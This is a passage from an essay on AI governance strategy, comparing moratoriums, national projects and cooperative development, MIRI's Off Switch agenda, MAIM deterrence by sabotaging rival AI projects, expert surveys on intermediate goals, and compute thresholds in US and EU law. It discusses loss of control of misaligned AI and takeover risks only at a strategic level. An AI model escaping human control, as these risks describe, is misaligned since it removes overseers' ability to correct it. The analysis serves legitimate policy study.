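That last recommendation is awkward because a worldwide moratorium is the hardest of the three strategies to bring about. To isolate the effect of the two variables, the comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. A government can't make those assumptions. A failed moratorium might be worse than none if it slowed the most careful developers but not the others.

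The order in which governments try the strategies also matters. They can start with cooperation and tighten the rules later, but an arms race is difficult to stop once a rival has joined. Ending a moratorium can be dangerous because, if chips have kept improving during it, developers could make several years' progress very quickly. Anyone unsure which strategy is best therefore has reason to favour cooperation, provided they expect to learn more before it is too late to switch.

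### The same facts with harder alignment

Much can depend on a single assumption. As an invented example, suppose transformative AI is about five years away and American developers lead Chinese ones by a year. Suppose also that the danger from war, misuse and seizures of power is 10% under cooperative development, 15% with an American national project, and 25% with an attempted moratorium, which could collapse and leave the least careful developers in the lead.

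Let d be the chance that developers lose control of their systems under cooperative development. A national project halves this chance because the government can insist on more safety work. An attempted moratorium reduces it to a fifth by giving researchers many more years. If the disasters don't overlap, the total risks in percentage points are:

- cooperative development: 10 + d
- national project: 15 + 0.5d
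- moratorium: 25 + 0.2d

| Difficulty of alignment | d | Cooperative development | National project | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | **12%** | 16% | 25.4% |
| Moderate | 20% | 30% | **25%** | 29% |
| Very hard | 80% | 90% | 55% | **41%** |

Every row has the same timeline, rivals and other dangers, but the best plan changes twice. A person who moves from the first row to the last would also want the governance field to do quite different work.

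If alignment is easy, a strict training ceiling would mostly delay useful systems, including ones that could strengthen defences. People in governance would do better to work on safety testing, reporting rules and defensive technology. If alignment is moderately hard, the government might apply a ceiling to private companies but exempt its own project. Lawyers would then need to work out how courts and legislators could restrain whoever runs that project. If alignment is very hard, the ceiling has to apply to everybody, including armed forces, and the most valuable experts are those who can track chips, inspect data centres and negotiate a treaty.

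The middle row depends heavily on the assumption that a national project would be more careful. If the pressure to beat China cancels out the extra safety work, the project's total becomes 15 + d, which is worse than cooperative development at every level of difficulty. The choice is then between cooperation and a moratorium, and the moratorium is better once d is above about 19%. Two people can therefore agree on how hard alignment is and still disagree about the plan, because they have different expectations of how governments would behave in a race.

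### Four scenarios and an off switch

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that alignment is hard and that racing to build advanced AI increases the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team's research agenda, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the danger of each.

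| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch resembled the situation in 2025, with private companies developing AI under few restrictions. MIRI didn't expect it to last, because governments would want more control once AI became important to their security. The team was also pessimistic about defensive acceleration, since some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

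A US National Project would have to stay ahead of other countries, prevent theft, avoid war, control its own systems, turn its technical lead into lasting security, and stop anyone in the government from using AI to seize power. If each of these six steps independently had a 90% chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 53% chance. MIRI gave no such figure, but it considered several of the steps very difficult and called the strategy reckless.

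The team favoured an Off Switch, meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development if it decided to. A halt might begin with an emergency response, followed by a pause of months or years and then a moratorium lasting decades. MIRI wanted a halt but recognised that there wasn't enough political will for one, so its immediate request was to build the switch. People less worried about alignment might also want the switch for dealing with terrorism or an international crisis.

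The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor computing during a halt and what they could control apart from chips. Answering many of these would also help a national project. For instance, a way to measure what rivals can do would help both a country that wants to stay ahead and inspectors who want everyone to stop.

The table rates the danger in each scenario but not the chance that governments can bring that scenario about, so it makes the halt look better than it would to a government deciding what to attempt. MIRI acknowledged that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and was "not a complete strategy", since it doesn't settle how development should resume. These problems weaken the case for building the switch less than the case for relying on a halt, because the switch could be useful even if nobody ever agreed to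 a permanent halt.

The labels on these maps can also mislead, because the maps have only three or four categories and a proposal can fit more than one. The 2024 comparison listed Anthropic as a supporter of cooperative development, while MIRI based its national project category partly on the writings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested that a coalition of democracies should keep the lead in AI. Both descriptions have some basis, since Amodei's proposal combines cooperation and racing.

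### Deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's fourth scenario came from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign a treaty, and they thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

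The argument is that a country has reason to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, perhaps with a cyberattack on a data centre or even a missile strike, if the project is close to success and the country fears that the rival will either dominate it or lose control of the system. A rival that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

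AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* describes deterrence as one of three parts of the plan. The others are nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces through AI. The plan partly resembles both the moratorium and the national project, because it restrains the most extreme development while letting countries compete below that level.

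An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but would have to sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeded. To do that, the country must notice the danger, have a way to stop the project in time, and be willing to risk war. If each has an 80% chance, sabotage happens only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A government that thinks superintelligence would make it permanently secure might accept those odds.

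MIRI raised the related problem that deterrence requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt. Projects were probably highly visible while frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. States might have to cooperate closely to keep their projects visible to each other, and MIRI thought the arrangement could end up much like its Off Switch.

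In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the forecast that countries will attack each other's projects from the conclusions people draw from it. The distinction is useful because someone can agree that such attacks are likely and still think planning around them is a mistake. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of great-power conflict, but points out that states facing this sort of threat have sometimes started preventive wars.

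In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (September 2025) replied to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever strategists recommended, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good reply to the objection that sabotage is dangerous, since refusing to discuss it won't prevent it. It is less convincing on the problem of timing, because two governments can both want stable deterrence and still disagree about whether a particular data centre has crossed the threshold for sabotage.

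### Plans that keep the choice open

By 2026, some strategists were trying to reduce the danger without choosing a winner or a speed for AI development. In a RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, while keeping as many long-term options as possible. The plan suits people who distrust forecasts, but it would be much less useful to people who think alignment is very hard, because a resilient industry can still build a system it can't control.

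*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, used game theory to study the race. Once added to the model, the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A simpler invented game shows how this can happen.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 6 units of benefit. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each expects 5. Racing is then better whatever the other country does. Now suppose that any race has a probability r of ending in a disaster that wipes out the gains and leaves each country with a loss of 20 units. A country that races alone then expects 10(1 − r) − 20r = 10 − 30r, which is less than 6 once r is above about 13%.

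Above that level, a country does best to hold back if its rival does too. But fear alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. If r is 30% and the rival races, a country expects to lose 2.5 units by racing too and 6 by holding back. Each country therefore needs good evidence that the other has stopped, which inspections could provide. Rivals who would otherwise reject a training ceiling may find it attractive if both believe that alignment is hard.

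*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions that supporters of rival plans could accept. People need a way to live with AI that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and the world needs a security system stable enough for people to build that way of life. Almost everyone could endorse these conditions, but they are too broad to settle whether a government should race, regulate or stop.

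Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* is more specific about what governments should do while undecided. It recommends reporting requirements for companies, protection for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be very small. Winter and Bullock contrast this approach with leaving safety to the market and with precautionary restrictions such as moratoriums, which might stifle useful innovation or push it into countries with less oversight.

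Like MIRI's Off Switch, their proposal would build capacity before governments decide whether to use it. But Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, while MIRI expects catastrophe by default. The difference matters if the capacity takes ten years to build and dangerous AI arrives in three. Winter and Bullock's proposal is meant to keep the government's options open, but it wouldn't slow anything down, so the government might lose its most important option before the capacity is ready.

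Some people instead start by asking what a good future would be like. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, describes five rough clusters. In one, great wealth makes cooperation more attractive than conflict. In another, communities with different values live side by side and anyone can leave. In the other three, humanity postpones permanent choices until it understands them better, strikes a deal with AI systems for a share of the universe, or lets AI work out what people would want on reflection. The essay finds that such visions usually lack any account of how to reach them. By Convergence's definition they are end states without strategies, so a government can't yet use them to decide what to do about training runs.

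Knowing which measures are useful under several plans helps people who can't choose one. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine plans for avoiding war, takeover by misaligned AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They rated each plan's feasibility as well as its effect on these dangers, which MIRI's table doesn't do. Better cybersecurity at AI companies was desirable under almost all the plans, but increasing the American lead over China was desirable under fewer because some plans rely on a balance of power.

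People who aim for different outcomes can agree on cybersecurity only up to a point. Protection against criminals helps under nearly any plan, but perfect protection against foreign governments would weaken deterrence by sabotage, since a rival couldn't see or disrupt a dangerous project. Similarly, the two former fellows studying secret training runs can work together on detection for years, but when an inspector finds an illegal data centre, one will want to close it, while the other may first want to know whether it belongs to their own side.

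## Whether research can show which goals to pursue

The two former fellows could settle their argument if research showed whether a worldwide halt or an American lead was the safer aim. The case for putting strategy first depends on research being able to show this. If research identifies the safer aim only half the time, it is no better than a coin toss, and a field that waits for it loses years it could have spent training inspectors.

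### The view from the main funder

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, so he was in a good position to judge how such research had gone. The funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) blamed three bottlenecks. Few people shared the longtermist motive, and even fewer also had the right skills. Nobody knew which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. It was also hard to design research projects that would help identify those goals and that people without the longtermist motive could carry out, mostly because people approach a question differently when they care about different outcomes.

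The bottlenecks made one another worse. If the funder had known which goals to support, it could have paid any competent person to pursue them, whatever their motives. But it needed longtermist researchers to identify the goals, and there weren't many.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and reported very little consensus. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and the answer to that question nearly determines whether a training ceiling is a good idea. They also disagreed about the most likely routes to catastrophe, and about whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with methods like today's. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

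Muehlhauser thought some research had helped a little in choosing goals, including forecasts of AI progress, CSET's work on the chip supply chain and Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He thought the gains were small partly because the value of a goal depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. Studying the others might therefore help more. But he also found agreement harder to reach than in pandemic preparedness, where Open Philanthropy funded work for the same longtermist reasons, so concern for the far future can't fully explain the difficulty.

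### Had anyone really tried?

In July 2021 a reader posting as weeatquince, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, replied to Muehlhauser's essay. The reader was surprised to hear that research into which goals to pursue was hard, and wrote that hardly anyone seemed to have attempted it. People planning for the long term in forestry or technology policy would normally list the possible goals, describe several plausible futures, test each option against them and run tabletop exercises, but weeatquince had seen very little of this in longtermist work. Staff at several of the field's research organisations had also said that nobody was doing it.

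weeatquince had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals. One was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions in a crunch time. This led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any given time. But over the years people had done a fair amount of it in private, and it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. People disagreed even about the goal of making governments better informed about AI. Some thought it harmful, while others thought it wouldn't matter much.

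The private work is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders couldn't criticise it or build on it. Its failure to persuade a small circle doesn't show what open research could achieve. But weeatquince's example was easy partly because it avoided the hardest question. The goal of a well-equipped government doesn't settle whether that government should adopt a training ceiling.

### A survey of 53 goals

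Open Philanthropy then commissioned something close to the consensus-building exercise that weeatquince had said was missing. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 of them (47%) replied. The questionnaire, described in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals and which other goals they would suggest. It also asked for their theory of victory, their estimate of the existential risk from AI, and when they expected transformative AI.

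The questionnaire used two examples from global development, cheaper malaria vaccines and better literacy in sub-Saharan Africa, to explain how broad an intermediate goal should be. Many different projects could serve each goal. Most people would also agree that reaching these goals would be good, but Muehlhauser couldn't say that of many goals in AI governance.

Rethink Priorities gives a summary of the answers only to people who request access, and expects them to follow its policy on sharing. The questions are public but the ratings are not, so readers without access can't tell how far the respondents agreed. One reader found the list of goals valuable mainly because it showed how much there was to do. Two training programmes put the report on their reading lists.

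One of the survey's authors later pointed out that it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT and other events had since created openings for policies that had looked unrealistic, so the author expected readers to notice some odd omissions. Any survey that asks about funding has this problem. Respondents may give a goal a low rating because they think it is harmful or because it seems politically impossible, and only the second judgement should change when politicians become interested in AI.

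The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to using a survey at all. In the comments on his essay *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), he agreed that it was worth working out which intermediate goals were valuable. But he thought researchers should start from the desired end, such as people not dying because of AI, and reason backwards to what would have to happen first. They should then try hard to find faults in the resulting ideas and collect thorough information about the available options. The main purpose would be to discover goals and obstacles nobody had thought of. He thought a survey was better for creating common knowledge, so that everyone knows what everyone else thinks.

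Wentworth's method of reasoning backwards from a goal works well when people agree on the goal and the threat. If the goal is to keep control of very powerful AI systems, someone may need the power to stop the largest training runs. That requires knowing where the runs happen, and therefore where the chips are, so a register of chips becomes an intermediate goal. Someone who mainly fears a dictator with AI would instead reason back to limits on what a government can do with such a register. The method makes the disagreement easier to see, but people still have to decide which danger is greater.

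### Goals that can change sign

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was ready to name policies that he thought would probably reduce existential risk. He wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) that much had changed in two years. His list included licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of chips, safety tests with an independent auditor, compulsory incident reports, and a way to shut down training runs quickly. He thought that none of these ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good.

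He had also changed his mind about a policy that wasn't on the list, "US boosting", which includes subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured it, but recent analyses had nudged him towards expecting net harm, partly because the money might make transformative AI arrive sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. This is good evidence that research can affect a careful person's view of whether a goal is worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that the new view is correct, since Muehlhauser was so unsure of it.

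He also published the list because people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. No amount of forecasting would have removed all of the opposition. The economist Tyler Cowen expected security features on chips to drive computing underground, but he also objected to what he saw as a proposal for a surveillance society.

A later attempt to choose policies shows why it can be so hard to establish whether pursuing a goal would help or harm. For *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh worked with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group traces how a proposal would play out in detailed scenarios, and Marsh found that many attractive ideas look messy when examined this way. He was fully comfortable with only a few specific policies: a temporary joint committee of Congress on AGI, a register of AI chips, and preparations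 to convert data centres so that they could run approved models but not train new ones.

People at the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether export controls on chips were good. The controls could strengthen America's position in a race, which might either encourage or prevent an agreement with China. For example, suppose an agreement to slow down is worth 60 units to each country, and controls make racing worth 8 units more to the United States and 8 fewer to China. Compared with racing, the agreement then becomes more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States.

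| | Value of racing before controls | Value of racing after controls | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China reluctant | US 50, China 65 | US 58, China 57 | China now prefers the agreement |
| Both willing | US 55, China 55 | US 63, China 47 | The US now prefers to race |

The policy is the same in both rows, but it makes an agreement possible in the first and impossible in the second. Real negotiators could change the terms to keep both sides interested, so the effect would be less abrupt. Still, researchers can show that the effect depends on how much each government wants a deal, but they can't determine how much that is, because both governments have reason to hide it.

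The policies that Marsh did recommend resemble the modest goal that weeatquince had proposed in 2021, because they would mainly help a government understand AI and keep its options open. Marsh admitted that bringing more AI experts into government could backfire, for example by making it easier for the president's administration to take control of the industry. He could still reach a decision, because he considered this drawback minor compared with the benefits.

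In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went further and published "Plan A", its best account of how the world could get through the arrival of AGI. *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a road map rather than another prediction. This is much closer to the work Wentworth wanted, and it gives critics a specific proposal to argue against. Its success as strategy research will depend on whether it persuades people who began with a different plan.

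### Clarity, consensus or coherence

Researchers may help the field even if they don't persuade one another. In Maas's terms, the field can have strategic clarity and coherence without consensus, if each group has a sound plan and none wrecks another's work.

Maas also divided research into four orders. The first three study the problem's strategic parameters, identify options and provide a theory of victory for choosing among them, which roughly matches the parts of his later review. Fourth-order work, which includes Maas's fifteen perspectives, compares these theories. It would show, for example, whether a campaign for a ceiling would spoil someone else's plan for a national project.

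In 2022 he thought the existing work was rich but hadn't persuaded a large part of the community of any one view. That is less worrying if the field can do without consensus, and a simple model suggests that it often can. Suppose 90 people each choose among three plans. Only one will work, and the chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. Suppose the value of the work on the right plan grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, because the first few do the most useful things.

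If everyone agrees on the plan most likely to be right, the expected value is 0.4 × √90, or about 3.8. If 30 people work on each plan, one group is certain to be right and the value is √30, or about 5.5, so agreement would make this field worse off. But if the groups interfere with one another enough to halve each group's effect, the value of dividing the work falls to about 2.7, and everyone would do better to choose one plan.

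The field therefore needs clarity within each group and coherence between the groups more than it needs consensus. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy, a funder, could also devote large sums to a goal without expert consensus, although he took the lack of consensus as a sign that the underlying questions were difficult.

Laws are the main exception, because a legislature has to decide whether to pass a ceiling on AI training, while researchers can study three plans at once. Consensus would be most valuable for decisions like this one, which depend on whether AI progress should be slower, but Muehlhauser found very little consensus on that question.

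### What recent reviews have settled

Much of the prioritisation work since then has avoided the question of whether an intervention does more good than harm. Dickens's review of the AI safety landscape, commissioned by Rethink Priorities, found that advocacy was neglected. Dickens had three months and no background in policy, so he limited the review to two subjects, advocacy about existential risk and the effects of transformative AI on animals. He spent little time on which policies were best because he thought many could help. Ideally, he wrote, researchers would take 10 to 20 years to develop a consensus and then advocate for it, but by then it would probably be too late.

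This is nearly the reverse of Flynn's argument for finishing disentanglement research first. Flynn worried that a wrong law would be hard to undo, while Dickens thought legislators could improve a weak one later. Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and had the impression that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though he also found cases where it didn't. This addresses the concern that early laws will do too little, but not that they will do harm.

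American rules could slow down careful developers while reckless ones elsewhere continue. Dickens acknowledged this argument and thought global cooperation could avoid the problem, but didn't discuss it further because he couldn't do so briefly. The argument is one of the main reasons people disagree about whether regulation does more good than harm, so his review is more useful for finding neglected work than for deciding whether a training ceiling is wise.

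Researchers' task is easier when somebody has already chosen the goal. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts identified the most important and most cost-effective ways to make AI more secure. For *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research, and favoured work on early warning and monitoring. These exercises can help a funder who wants better security or safer models, but in Rozendal and colleagues' terms, they come after the strategic choice.

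*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar scope. Its contributors, AI researchers from around the world, agreed that risk management still needs critical scientific progress, but they did not agree that a lack of science is the main obstacle. They also asked policymakers to make frontier developers report more, so that researchers would have evidence to study. The CeSIA essay gives this as one of its reasons for wanting governments to act.

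### Whether agreement has grown

Experts already largely agreed in 2023 on what AI companies should do. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts about 50 safety and governance practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that labs should follow a given practice, and 98% agreed with each of seven practices, including having outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. The respondents who reached this near-consensus on practices included Muehlhauser and Dafoe, who knew how little the field agreed on strategy.

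The survey's wording probably raised agreement. Few people will deny that a company should have "appropriate" safety restrictions, and respondents didn't have to choose between practices or say what they would give up for them. They disagreed most often with the statement that laboratories shouldn't deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, though only 16.2% did so. This is one of the few practices in the survey that directly concern the pace of AI.

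A much larger study found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The experts mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies had the greatest responsibility for reducing the risks.

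They agreed much less about which risks mattered most. Each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24, so random choices would give each risk about 12.5%. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, and the concentration of power got 23.5%. The severity ratings of the leading risks were also close, with the top five all scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

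The experts did expect action to help. They put the chance that competition between developers would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 7% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But Saeri and colleagues described those efforts only briefly, and acknowledged that the experts may have imagined different policies. The study therefore supports acting on competition between developers, but it doesn't show whether a training ceiling, a liability law or a treaty would be the right action.

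Foreign policy experts disagree about some of the facts that strategists need. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal (2026) report that 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. A training ceiling is much easier to enforce if there are only a few such actors. Brandt and Segal think the split probably reflects different views about whether progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. The experts largely agreed, however, that domestic institutions would not keep up with AI; only 5% thought they would.

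Funding has grown, but it is a poor measure of agreement. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In 2021 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, couldn't find enough good grants in AI governance. It now has more promising projects than its staff can assess. However, the funding totals don't show that it has resolved its doubts about governance, because they cover different kinds of work. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research.

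Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one reason for moving faster. A funder may reasonably accept more uncertainty when waiting is more harmful, so higher spending can reflect urgency as much as knowledge.

Policy writers have also become more willing to recommend action without knowing how fast AI will progress. After AI company employees called on governments to "pace" frontier development, Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, concluded that it was still unclear how much automating AI research would speed up progress or how severe the risks would be, but they thought this uncertainty justified some preparation. "Low-regret" measures are ones that people won't much regret if their main worry proves wrong. This approach is sensible, but it selects the policies that depend least on the disputed question.

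Agreement has probably grown on measures that make AI development more visible and governments better prepared, but there is little sign of growing agreement on whether to slow AI down or strengthen one country against another. Even the first judgement is tentative, because nobody has published results from asking the same people the same questions about goals in different years.

### What would settle it

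Rethink Priorities could ask the 107 people from the 2022 survey to rate the same 53 goals again, adding new goals where necessary. Respondents would rate separately how good success would be and how feasible it is, so that a change in political feasibility wouldn't be mistaken for a change in views about which goals are good. They would also say what had changed their minds.

The organisers could separate the effect of research from that of events by giving a randomly chosen half of the respondents the best arguments on both sides of a few disputed goals before they answered. If people who had expected a training ceiling to do harm and people who had expected it to do good moved closer together only in that half, research would be having the effect that the strategy-first view depends on. If each side only became surer of its original view, the result would match Muehlhauser's experience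 with the private work.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Discouragingly, neither side moved very far towards the other. But they were debating the overall risk, and people may agree more easily about a narrower question, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.

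People in a small field can persuade one another of a mistake, so convergence wouldn't prove that the shared answer was right. Respondents would also have to record predictions that events could contradict. Someone who thinks an American ceiling would give China the lead could predict how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if American ones slowed down. If the people who changed their minds after reading the research then made better predictions than those who didn't, funders would have a strong reason to pay for more strategy research before backing a ceiling. If their predictions were no better, the money would be better spent on training inspectors.

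## Whether forecasts and threat models change what governance does

Research that reliably picked the right goals would still have little effect if governments and AI companies ignored it. Their biggest decisions have often followed dramatic events. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 President Biden had ordered American developers to report their largest training runs and the European Union had agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models.

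The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s. A "policy window" opens when the public notices a problem and politicians are willing to act, and it usually closes soon. But Kingdon also thought politicians in a hurry tend to pick proposals specialists have been developing for years. If so, research rarely causes a decision by itself, but it can determine what the decision is. One way to check is to take particular pieces of research and ask what would probably have happened without them, and what would have happened without the events.

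### From scaling research to legal thresholds

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that language models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power. They measured improvement by "loss", which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When neither data nor model size is a constraint, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. This 11% fall matters because models with a lower loss generally also wrote better code and answered harder questions.

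This gave regulators a rough sign of a model's ability that they could calculate before the model was trained, whereas tests of what it can do have to wait until it exists. A common estimate of the computing a training run needs is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words in the training text). By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

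Biden's order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, although it can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and places additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The model in the example would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Both laws let developers build models of any size if they carry out these duties, so neither is a training ceiling.

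Much of the urgency about regulating general-purpose models came from ChatGPT. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models. National governments were already discussing such rules in 2022, but the computing threshold came out of negotiations in late 2023, when the rules for these models were among the most disputed parts of the law.

The event doesn't explain why governments on both sides of the Atlantic counted operations. Most of the AI Act sorts systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and without the scaling research the EU would probably have sorted general-purpose models that way too, or by their number of users. The origin of the particular number is harder to trace. Some researchers were already using 10^26 operations to define a frontier model in 2023, but it was also a convenient round figure above the training compute of every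 model then known.

The threshold also outlasted Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California adopted the same one eight months later. By January 2026 there were enough such rules that METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published a guide for developers' staff covering California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

### How long a threshold stays useful

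*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a GovAI forecast, estimates how many models will cross these thresholds. It starts from the total computing power that will be available for AI, then divides the part for training among models of different sizes according to trends from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and between 45 and 148 will have taken more than 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). A regulator with enough staff to examine a dozen developers closely could then have hundreds of models to supervise.

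One alternative is a threshold that rises with the computing used by the largest model. The median forecast is about 15 models a year that use at least a tenth as much computing as the largest model at the time of their release. It is about seven for a threshold of a third, and 21 or 22 for a threshold of about a thirtieth. These medians stay roughly level from year to year, though the uncertainty is wide.

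A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it is less suitable for some dangers. If a model trained with about 10^26 operations can help make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer when another company trains one a hundred times larger. A developer would also need to know the size of its rivals' models, which they often keep secret. Relative thresholds therefore suit rules about the most advanced developers better than rules about a specific dangerous ability.

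There is little sign that the forecast changed either law. It appeared in April 2025, after the AI Act had passed, and California still chose a fixed threshold in SB 53 that autumn. Legislators did plan for the thresholds to be revised. The European Commission can change the one in the AI Act, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027.

The computation used to run a model is a more serious difficulty. "Reasoning" models work through a problem before they answer, and often do better if they work for longer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 for the model with 400 billion parameters. A user who lets it write a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand uses a thousand times as much computation on the answer. Training computation is the same in both cases, so the model's legal status doesn't change.

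OpenAI's own figures show that a measure of early training can miss much of a model's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and from reasoning. Both laws count later training towards their thresholds, but not the computing used to run the models for customers.

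GovAI researchers studied the governance of this shift in 2025, after the AI Act had passed. Legislators could respond by adding capability tests and using the computing threshold mainly to decide which models to test. But people would then have to agree on what counts as a dangerous test result, a problem that computing thresholds had avoided.

### A threat model with numbers in it

Research on biological misuse is the best example of work that tries to answer that question. In Righetti's December 2025 threat model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Officials can compare that increase with the cost of a safeguard.

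The risk reaches 1.0% only if AI improves both graduates' laboratory skill and their planning. A much simpler model than Righetti's, with invented inputs, shows how the two improvements combine. Suppose one science graduate somewhere in the world tries to start an epidemic each year. If 5% of graduates could make the pathogen, and 3% of those who made it would succeed with the rest of the attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. If AI raises the share who could make the pathogen by Righetti's ten percentage points, to 15%, and the success rate for the rest of the attack to 6.7%, the chance is 0.15 × 0.067, or about 1.0%.

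In this example, better laboratory skill triples the risk, and better planning slightly more than doubles it. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the starting point. If only 2% of graduates could make the pathogen to begin with, adding ten percentage points would multiply the risk sixfold without any help in planning.

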